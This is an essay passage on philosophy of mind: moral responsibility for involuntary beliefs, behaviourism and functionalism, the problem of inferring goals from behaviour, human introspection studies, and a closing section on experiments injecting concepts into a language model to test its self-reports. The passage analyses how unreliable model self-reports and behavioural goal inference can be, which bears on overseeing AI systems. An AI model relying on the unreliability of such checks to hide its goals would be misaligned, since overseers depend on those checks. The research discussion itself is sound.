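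Wallace-Wolf (2021) argues in *Think Again* that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, and that thinking partly consists in believing and intending whatever seems warranted, even when it isn't. If so, a law against wicked conclusions interferes with reasoning itself.

### Blame without voluntary control

People can be to blame even when the law may not punish them. In "Involuntary Sins" (1985), Robert Adams argues that people are responsible for some states of mind they can't help, such as unjustified anger, contempt and ingratitude. Adams thinks a man who realises he has been ungrateful should reproach himself for the ingratitude, and not just for neglecting his character. His hardest case is someone whose education in the Hitler Youth left him with abhorrent beliefs. Adams considers this person blameworthy for holding the beliefs, even though he may have done nothing wrong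 in acquiring them. Adams does not think the state should punish people for such states of mind.

The opposing view is that people can fairly be blamed only for what they control voluntarily. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people can't have a duty to act from a particular motive, because they can't produce a motive in themselves by choice. Those who hold the voluntary-control view can still criticise the ungrateful man for earlier choices, such as avoiding any thought of what he owed others. If the graduate of the Hitler Youth made no such choice, as may be the case, they would have to say that his beliefs are false and dangerous but that he is not to blame for them.

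Angela Smith argues that people can be responsible for attitudes they don't voluntarily control. In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005), she describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She didn't choose to forget, but she felt she owed her friend an apology, because forgetting seemed to reflect how much the friendship mattered to her. On Smith's account, people are answerable for attitudes that depend on their judgement, because it makes sense to ask them to justify those attitudes, as it wouldn't with a headache.

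In "Responsibility for Believing" (2008), Hieronymi argues that the feature of a belief that makes a person answerable for it also guarantees that it isn't voluntary. A belief, like an intention, embodies a person's answer to a question. Others can therefore ask for her reasons, and she can't adopt the belief just because she would like to have it.

The toxin puzzle supports Smith and Hieronymi. If nobody can form an intention merely because having it would be useful, a strict requirement of voluntary control would excuse Ruth's plan to lie and Jones's plan to kill. Defenders of the requirement could say deliberating gives people enough control over their intentions. But people also deliberate about what to believe and whom to resent, so this looser requirement would make them answerable for many of the attitudes the strict one was meant to exclude. The voluntary-control view is more convincing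 about penalties. It seems fair to ask the graduate of the Hitler Youth to defend his beliefs and give them up, even if he couldn't have avoided them, but much less fair to make him suffer for them.

Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about. She and Mark Schroeder give the example of a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who has wine spilled on her sleeve by another guest at a reception. When she gets home, her spouse smells the wine and concludes that she has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think that this belief itself wrongs her. Mendlow imagines someone who believes him to be miserly and dishonest because of his ethnicity. He would resent this even if the believer sincerely protested that the prejudice was involuntary.

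The prejudiced belief is easier to condemn because it is also a bad response to the evidence. The recovering alcoholic's spouse had some evidence, and if it was wrong to be convinced by it, morality sometimes requires people not to draw conclusions that their evidence would otherwise support. Basu accepts that moral considerations bear on what people should believe. A critic could say that the spouse's readiness to distrust her, or failure to ask, hurts the recovering alcoholic, rather than the belief itself. George Sher rejects the whole approach in *A Wild West of the Mind* (2021), arguing that morality forbids no thoughts or attitudes, however nasty.

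### Treating thoughts as deeds

Adams, Smith and Hieronymi do not hold people answerable for everything that crosses their minds. In a 1978 study by Stanley Rachman and Padmal de Silva, about four in five people without a psychiatric disorder reported unwanted, intrusive thoughts or impulses. A woman who pictures pushing a stranger off a station platform, and is horrified, has not judged that she should do it. The image doesn't express her answer to any question, so she has nothing to defend.

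Some people react to some of their thoughts as if they were deeds, a tendency psychologists call thought-action fusion. The standard questionnaire, which Shafran, Thordarson and Rachman published in 1996, contains 19 statements that people rate from 0 (disagree strongly) to 4 (agree strongly). Twelve concern morality, such as whether thinking of a cruel remark is almost as bad as making it. The other seven concern likelihood, such as whether imagining a friend having an accident makes the accident more likely. People with obsessional problems scored higher than people without them. Later studies also linked high scores to anxiety and depression, so the tendency isn't specific to obsessive-compulsive disorder.

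These correlations don't show what causes what, but an experiment by Eric Rassin and colleagues (1999) suggests that believing a thought does harm can make it harder to keep out. They connected students to fake brain-recording equipment and told them that it could detect the thought of an apple. They also told some of the students that each such thought might give another person an electric shock. Those students reported more thoughts of apples and more discomfort than the others.

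Agreeing with the moral statements isn't necessarily a symptom. Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin (2001) asked Jewish and Protestant Americans to judge people such as a man who thinks about having an affair. The Protestants judged him more harshly, and were more likely to believe that people can control such thoughts and that the thoughts lead to action. A high score on the questionnaire could therefore come from a demanding moral outlook, or from mistaking an intrusive image for something one wants to do.

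### Punishment and precaution

People who discover a dangerous intention don't have to wait until someone acts on it. If Foreman had found Jones's plan in a diary, he could have stopped driving to the school, and the police could have warned Jones or taken away his guns. To punish Jones for attempted murder, the state would need to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had done something to deserve it. A precaution has to be proportionate to the danger, and a modest probability of harm is enough to justify one that burdens people little. Valle's wife was sensible to move out with their daughter after finding his chats, even though the courts later found too little evidence that he intended to kidnap anyone.

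Some precautions are as harsh as punishments. Mendlow would let the police use a stun grenade on a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb, and he sees no objection in principle to detaining someone because of a thought alone. But the state would have to show that nothing milder could avert the danger, and he doubts that the state could ever show this. Several American states detain "sexually violent predators" after their prison sentences, but only those with a record of violent conduct.

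Officials can also do too little. In 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport. The Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the Home Secretary, reports that he had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme. Officials considered each referral separately and judged him unsuitable for closer assessment because he had no fixed ideology. He also had a conviction for a violent assault, and police had once found him with a knife in public, so the authorities had more than his thoughts to act on.

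## Can behaviour alone show what a mind believes and wants?

The investigators who read Valle's chats had to judge his intentions from what he had said and done. They had thousands of messages but not a complete record of his behaviour. Philosophers have asked whether even a complete record, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, would be enough.

Different beliefs can lead to the same action if they are paired with different desires. Suppose Ruth leaves home carrying an umbrella. The obvious explanation is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, but she might also expect sunshine and want shade. She might expect a dull, dry day and want to return the umbrella to the colleague who lent it to her. Or she might want good weather for a picnic and believe, superstitiously, that it never rains when she has an umbrella.

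More observation helps narrow down what Ruth believes and wants. If it rains and she keeps the umbrella folded, she probably didn't bring it to stay dry, unless she now thinks the wind would break it. Each new fact about her behaviour counts against some pairs of belief and desire, but we can usually keep a particular pair by crediting her with a further belief or desire.

### Beliefs as dispositions

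In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that believing something consists in having certain tendencies, and that it is a mistake to look for something behind the behaviour. A man who believes that the ice is thin, for example, tends to skate warily, warn other skaters and imagine accidents. Ryle compared belief to brittleness. When we call a glass brittle, we mean that it would break easily if struck, and we aren't describing a hidden event in the glass. This explains how someone can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, just as a glass is brittle while it sits on a shelf, and it also explains how people can know each other's minds.

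*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with the most influential objection to behaviourism. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone you hold out, but only if she realises what it is, doesn't suspect it's axle grease offered as a joke, and doesn't mind owing you a favour. So Ryle can't say what someone who wants an ice cream is disposed to do without mentioning her beliefs and her other desires. Even our descriptions of behaviour often assume something about the mind. A text used in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* points out that the same movements could be a throw, or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

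One response is to define belief and desire together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. This solves the ice cream example but not the umbrella example, because the definitions constrain beliefs and desires only in combination.

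### Pain that never shows

In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) used science fiction to attack behaviourism, the view that mental states are patterns of actual and potential behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, though they will mention it in a pleasant voice. His "super-super-spartans" don't even mention it, and pretend not to know what "pain" means. One of them may still be thinking that he can't bear another minute, and that a scream would disgrace his family.

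If this story makes sense, pain can occur without any of the behaviour we associate with it. Putnam compared pain to polio. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but once they discovered the virus, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. In his view, pain is likewise a cause of behaviour, and which behaviour it causes depends on the sufferer's beliefs and values.

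The article *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* replies that behaviourists have typically claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, and that few have claimed everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. This is a good answer to the super-spartans, who admit to their pain, but a weaker one to the super-super-spartans, who don't. A behaviourist could point out that they would scream if they stopped caring about disgrace, but that explains their pain partly by what they care about, which is another mental state. An essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy discusses imaginary people who have no experiences but act as if they did, and objects that a total pretence would be a way of life and not a pretence. The super-super-spartans are still pretending, though, because they know what they are hiding.

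Putnam also asked how anyone could discover that the super-super-spartans feel pain. He imagined scientists detecting "V-waves" from human brains and finding a fairly simple code that turns the waves into English sentences matching what people are silently thinking. The same code turns the super-super-spartans' V-waves into sentences about pain. Putnam thought this would be excellent evidence, because chance doesn't produce coherent English. He then imagined scientists discovering "W-waves", which only the super-super-spartans emit, and which decode as gloating that the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings. The scientists would then have good reason to doubt their first reading. Putnam therefore treats a reading of the brain as ordinary evidence, which later findings can overturn.

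### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson still treated behaviour as the evidence for what someone believes, but gave up Ryle's hope of matching each belief with its own dispositions. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he asked how someone could come to understand a speaker while knowing neither his language nor his beliefs. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The interpreter can take this to mean that it is raining only by assuming that Kurt is right about the weather. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and to look for the interpretation that best fits everything he says and does. This became known as the principle of charity. Davidson thought that interpreters have to make this assumption, because if someone's beliefs seemed mostly false and incoherent, we would have no reason to think we had identified them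 correctly.

Several interpretations may still fit equally well. Davidson accepted this and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature with different numbers. The comparison seems right for some small differences in wording, but it is much less convincing for Ruth and her umbrella, where she expects rain on one interpretation and sunshine on another.

Daniel Dennett developed the approach in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. You could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its circuits or its program, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and work out its best move. People do the same with each other. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman's husband tells her on the phone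 that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian physicist could reach the same prediction only by tracing vast numbers of particles, and would miss the pattern of beliefs and desires that made it easy for the listener.

Goldstein and Levinstein call views like Davidson's and Dennett's interpretationism. On these views, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Its internal workings don't directly matter. Critics object that this attributes beliefs and desires to too many things, since even a thermostat acts as if it wanted the room to be warm. Dennett replied that thermostats and people differ in degree, because much more of what people do makes sense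 only in terms of beliefs and desires. The hardest case for him would be something that behaves exactly like a person but doesn't think.

David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, allowed the interpreter much more evidence. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain as well as his behaviour, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. But someone could know where every particle in Karl is without knowing which of them amount to a belief about the weather. Lewis still needed principles to connect the physical facts to the mental ones, including a version of charity and the assumption that Karl's actions generally make sense given his beliefs and desires.

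### Roles and representations

Functionalists give inner states a larger part. They define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour results. In teaching notes on Putnam's later work, Protevi (2016) describes pain on this view as whatever detects damage, starts avoidance and calls for help. A computer could in principle have such a state. Functionalism can also account for the ice cream example, because a role can include other mental states, and for the super-spartans, whose determination to hide their pain affects how they behave.

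The worst problem for functionalism is that a system might have the right functional organisation without having a mind. Block describes a creature that looks and acts like a person but is run by a team of tiny people, who together reproduce the causal roles of a human being's mental states. It is hard to believe that the whole creature feels anything. A functionalist can reply by asking whether you would conclude that your closest friend had never had a thought if he turned out to be built like this.

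Jerry Fodor was more specific about what has to be inside a mind. According to his view, representationalism, which he set out in *The Language of Thought* (1975), Ruth believes that the project is late only if she has an inner representation that means the project is late and that functions as a belief in her reasoning. The best argument for this view is that thoughts seem to be built from reusable parts. Anyone who can think that Ruth distrusts Tom can also think that Tom distrusts Ruth, which we should expect if both thoughts use the same representations of Ruth, Tom and distrust.

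Fodor also required representations to have causal powers, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain. An outsider may be able to extract information that a system itself never uses. For example, tree rings carry information about past droughts, but that doesn't mean the tree remembers them.

Dennett's best counterexample was a chess program. A programmer complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but nothing in its code represented such a rule. The habit resulted from many other features working together. A representationalist can call this a habit rather than a belief, but many of the beliefs we attribute to people may be like this. If Ruth has always acted as though her manager can't take bad news, it would be strange to deny that she believes it just because she has no inner sentence stating it.

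### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's most famous example challenges the view that the right behaviour is enough. He starts from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Block imagines that a huge team of programmers has listed every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

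The machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

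Nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that the list would need 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, assuming 100 sentences an hour and 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences to choose from each time. But behaviourists were making a claim about what thinking is, so his argument only requires the machine to be conceivable. Some people reply that a thinking system must also avoid such an explosion of possibilities. Block points out that anyone who adds this condition already agrees with him that the inner process matters.

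Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. This would let behaviourists answer Block if the machine really did talk differently from a person. Its knowledge of current events would soon be out of date, for instance. But someone stranded on an island for 25 years would have the same problem, and we wouldn't doubt that he could think.

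Block's machine is a reason to think only that some inner processes rule out thought. He doesn't say which mechanisms are good enough, and he accepts that Martians whose mechanisms differ greatly from ours could be intelligent. No real machine could store the list, so sensible answers to a wide range of unexpected questions remain good evidence that something is doing more than looking them up.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

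The umbrella problem has a mathematical version. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a goal combined with a planner. The goal scores each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the goal and the planner from it.

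Suppose Ruth can either take her umbrella or leave it, and has one of two goals, to have it with her or to be without it. A planner assigns an action to each goal, so there are four possible planners:

| Planner | Action if she wants it with her | Action if she wants to be without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the goal | Take | Leave |
| Defeats the goal | Leave | Take |
| Always takes | Take | Take |
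| Always leaves | Leave | Leave |

Ruth takes the umbrella. Two of the four planners would have led her to take it if she wanted it with her, and two would have done so if she wanted to be without it. An observer who considered all four equally likely would therefore put the probability of her taking it at ½ under either goal. By Bayes' theorem, seeing her take it should not change his opinion about her goal.

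Watching her for longer doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows her policy, π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. For any goal *R*, there is a planner *p* that ignores the goal and produces that policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Every goal is therefore compatible with everything she would ever do.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and goal, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

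- Ruth has no goal, and her planner just lists what she does.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly.
- Her only goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation needs more detail. If Ruth wants to stay dry but sometimes forgets her umbrella or trusts the forecast too much, it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. It also has an equally simple opposite, in which the goal is reversed and the planner reverses any goal it receives before acting on it. The two reversals cancel out, so Ruth behaves in exactly the same way even though, in this version, she wants to get wet.

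The two researchers themselves say that the proof that every goal fits the behaviour is trivial. The results about simplicity depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

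The observer can still infer Ruth's goal if he makes fairly modest assumptions about how she plans. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her planner serves her goal, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the others. He should then expect an 80 per cent chance that she takes the umbrella if she wants it with her, and a 20 per cent chance if she doesn't. If he began with no opinion about her goal and sees her take it, he should now be 80 per cent confident that she wants it. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Others assume particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. These assumptions can mislead. If Ruth makes the same mistake every day, an observer who expects random errors will grow more and more confident that she is doing it on purpose.

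Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably, and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. People usually agree about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about charity earlier. He and Dennett would add that the absurd explanations aren't serious rivals, because wanting something partly means acting in ways that mostly make sense if you want it. This rules out the explanation that Ruth wants to get wet but is perfectly incompetent, but it helps less in ordinary cases, where an observer has to decide whether someone has an unusual goal or has made a mistake.

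### How often do people do what they intend?

People who don't do something may still have intended to do it. Psychologists have tested how closely people's actions match their intentions by asking them what they intend to do and then recording what they do.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments in which some participants received a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, such as exercise. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average treated person would have intended the behaviour more strongly than about 75 per cent of the untreated group, but would have done it more than only about 64 per cent of them. Because these were experiments, they are good evidence that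 changing an intention changes behaviour, though the change in behaviour is much smaller than the change in intention.

In *How Big Is the Physical Activity Intention–Behaviour Gap?* (2013), Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn pooled ten studies and found that 46 per cent of the people who intended to be active didn't follow through. Very few people were active without having intended to be. So regular exercise is fairly good evidence that a person meant to exercise, but inactivity is little evidence of what a person intended, since more than half of the inactive people had intended to be active.

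Exercise is an unusually hard resolution to keep. Some people forget, some change their minds, some are ill or busy, and some probably never had the intention they reported. An observer can't tell from the studies how Ruth would behave on Thursday, but they give him reason not to treat every failure to act as proof that the person never meant to. They also show that even if he had identified an intention correctly, he could predict only a limited amount from it.

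### What would looking inside settle?

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which two opposite goals could explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as confidently as if he had them. Alice calls, so they compare hands. She may want to win Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he probably will.

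Now suppose that we can read the procedure Alice followed. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. For a representationalist like Fodor, finding out which procedure she used could settle what she wants, because that depends on which representations guide her and how. But we would need to know that the number we found represents her chance of winning. Labels in a computer program may help us identify what the number represents, but they can be wrong, and brains have no such labels.

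A functionalist, or Lewis, would treat the procedure as one more piece of evidence. A number that makes Alice call this hand might have a different effect in the next, so we need to know how it affects the rest of what she thinks and does. Putnam's W-waves are another reason for this caution. Block's machine shows that an inner reading can sometimes be decisive. If we found only a list of stored replies inside Alice, we would know that she wasn't thinking, though finding something richer wouldn't tell us what she was thinking.

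For Ryle, Davidson and Dennett, the procedure matters only as a guide to what Alice would do in other situations, such as a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards. If the two procedures led to the same behaviour in every possible situation, the three philosophers would see no further fact about whether she wanted the money or Bob. They would still find the procedure useful in practice, because nobody observes Alice in every possible situation.

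The easiest view to defend is that reading a mind's inner workings provides one more piece of evidence about what it believes and wants. Block's machine suggests that what happens inside can matter, though Dennett's chess program suggests that not every belief has its own representation. On this view, someone who could read Ruth's mind on Wednesday would learn something he couldn't learn from her slides, but he would still have to check it against what she says and does.

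## How well can people and language models report their own reasons?

Suppose Ruth lies, and the next day a friend asks her why. She says she wanted to protect her team's budget. She may be hiding a less flattering reason, such as fear of her manager. Or she may believe her answer and be wrong, because the fear influenced her without her realising it. Psychologists have studied this second possibility since the 1970s, using experiments in which they know more about what caused people's choices than those people do.

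### Stockings, faces and split brains

In the most famous of these studies, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

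In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related word pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students said they had chosen Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

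Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than consult a memory of how they decided. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave women a job applicant's file and varied five facts in it, including whether the applicant had excellent grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone.

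The two groups gave almost the same answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both groups were right about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence, since everyone knows that grades matter for that. But the readers' accounts of what made them like her correlated at −0.31 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that even an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

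A later experiment found that people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even by the most generous count afterwards.

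Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so the original choice sometimes still influenced their explanations. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. The fluency and confidence of an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is true, though the explanations of the real choices may still have been true.

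The most dramatic cases involve people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. After the operation, the left half, which usually controls speech, no longer receives what the right half sees. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to his right. The patient's right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux asked about the shovel, the patient began with "Oh, that's simple", according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, and said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

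Another patient, known as PS, could read with his right hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that when the experimenters showed the words "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood up and explained that he needed to stretch. These are cases of confabulation, in which someone sincerely gives a false account. But they involve a few people with unusual brains, so we can't infer from them how often other people confabulate.

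### Do people usually get it wrong?

The other experiments are unusual too. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken. A shopper choosing among four identical pairs of stockings has no good reason to prefer one, so any reason she gives is likely to be wrong. Johansson and colleagues say that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them.

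The shoppers' answers can also be interpreted in other ways. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that a pair's position might have made it look brighter. A shopper who said she chose it for its brightness would then have reported her reason correctly, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Or she might have taken the question as a request to justify her choice rather than to explain what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tested whether people know the causes of their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding.

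The best evidence that people often know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In each of three studies, the researchers recruited 300 people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with estimates based on the choices themselves. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when the researchers left such people out.

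Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants still described their own reasons more accurately than the observers did. They therefore passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, even against observers who knew much more than a general description. They were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the features, including whether they had used a shortcut such as looking only at the most important one. Since all nine features were in front of them, the studies don't show that they would have noticed an influence like the position of the stockings.

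People may also be able to learn to report some of their thoughts better. The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and he interviews them about it within 24 hours. He treats the first day or so as practice, because beginners tend to describe what they assume they usually think. After several rounds, some people who were sure they always think in words discover that they rarely do.

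Hurlburt asks people about a single moment while the memory is fresh, and doesn't ask why they had a thought, so his method avoids the main problems that Nisbett and Wilson identified. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who wrote a book with him, doubts that it avoids all of them, because the interviews might teach people what to say. The reports are hard to check, since nobody else experienced the moment. Hurlburt's work is good evidence that people can learn to give more careful and specific reports, but weaker evidence that the reports are true.

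Morris (2025) proposes in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people miss some of their own mental processes because they aren't paying attention to them, so training might help. Similarly, people who are concentrating on a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, though they see the gorilla easily if they attend to it. Morris describes the evidence for his proposal as circumstantial, and much of it comes from therapies that teach people to notice automatic thoughts. He doesn't expect attention to reveal the low-level workings of memory or perception.

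### Interpreting ourselves and making up our minds

Peter Carruthers, who argued that decisions are passive, thinks that we learn about our own attitudes much as we learn about other people's. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he holds that we are directly aware only of sensory things such as sights, feelings, mental images and the words we say to ourselves. Suppose Ruth hears herself silently say "I'll tell them we're on schedule". Those words could express a decision, a joke or a rehearsal of something she doesn't intend to say. On Carruthers's view, she has to interpret them, and does so too quickly to notice.

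On this view, nobody feels that they are guessing about their own reasons, which explains why the split-brain patients didn't. The view is also consistent with the results of Morris and colleagues, because someone choosing a home can draw on what she silently says to herself and on twinges of dislike, whereas the observer sees only her choices.

The theory's boldest claim, that people interpret even their present beliefs and decisions, has less support. Most confabulation studies concern the causes of past actions. An experiment by Gary Wells and Richard Petty (1980) comes closer to testing the claim. Students who nodded while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test their headphones, agreed with it more than students who shook their heads. Those who nodded may have taken this as a sign that they agreed, or the nodding may have changed their opinions, which they then reported correctly.

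A rival theory starts from an observation by Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the state of the world, without needing to examine your own mind. Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people are entitled to answer questions about their own minds this way because what they believe is up to them to settle. When Ruth concludes that lying is the best option and resolves to do it, she knows what she intends because she has just made up her mind.

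Moran's theory therefore depends on thinking being active. If Ruth's conclusions merely happened to her, she would have to wait and see what she had decided, as a bystander would. Her thinking is active enough if her intention is her answer to the question of what to do, and depends on what she takes to be good reasons. She needn't be able to form an intention at will, which the toxin puzzle suggests nobody can do. Moran contrasts this with someone who is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, but knows it only from evidence her analyst has pointed out, as she might know about a stranger's anger.

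The main difficulty is with attitudes a person already has. Suppose Ruth has decided whether to lie, and on Wednesday a friend asks what she intends to do. If she answers by considering again whether to lie, she may change her mind. Her answer would then describe her new intention instead of the one her friend asked about. Because people tend not to reconsider their intentions, she will usually just recall what she decided, and she may remember it wrongly.

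Moran's account still works much better for decisions than for their hidden causes. Ruth can settle what she will do, and which considerations she counts in favour of it, by thinking about whether to lie, but she can't discover in this way that fear of her manager made the budget seem so important. Similarly, a shopper can know that she judges the right-hand stockings the best without knowing what role their position played, because she never treated position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar distinction, accepting that people know their present sensations and what they are attending to, and usually know their own plans better than observers do.

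### Putting a thought into a language model

Language models have learned from text in which people describe their inner lives, so they can produce convincing descriptions of themselves whether or not those descriptions are true. But researchers can use steering to alter a model's activations and see whether its reports change accordingly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiments of this kind in October 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researchers recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a list of numbers representing bread. They then told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. They injected a concept, by steering with its list of numbers,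 on only some of the trials.

In one case, the list came from comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything about loudness. If it had written about loudness first, it could have inferred the injection from its own words, just as a person might realize a song is in her head because she has been humming it.

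Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the researchers injected the concept at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions that Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms, and models without the later stages of training performed no better than chance.

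To check whether the injection simply made the model more likely to say yes, the researchers injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Yes answers did not increase. They also tested whether the injection made the model more likely to talk about bread, so that it claimed to detect a thought only because this was the easiest way to bring the subject up. In this version, they invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

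These controls make it likely that something inside the model registered the injection and affected its answer. They don't show that the rest of the answer was accurate. The model's description of a thought as "overly intense", for example, may have been embellishment. The researchers call the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

Such a model's denials would be weak evidence that no injection occurred. Suppose half of 100 trials include an injection, and the model reports 20 per cent of the injections and never gives a false alarm. It will deny detecting anything in 90 trials and be wrong in 40 of them. A denial should therefore lower our estimate of the chance of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent.

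A "yes" is much stronger evidence in this example, but it is weaker evidence when the thing reported is rare. A model that gives no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. If only one trial in 100 contained an injection, a model with that rate would give roughly 15 false alarms for every correct report.

### Did the model mean to say it?

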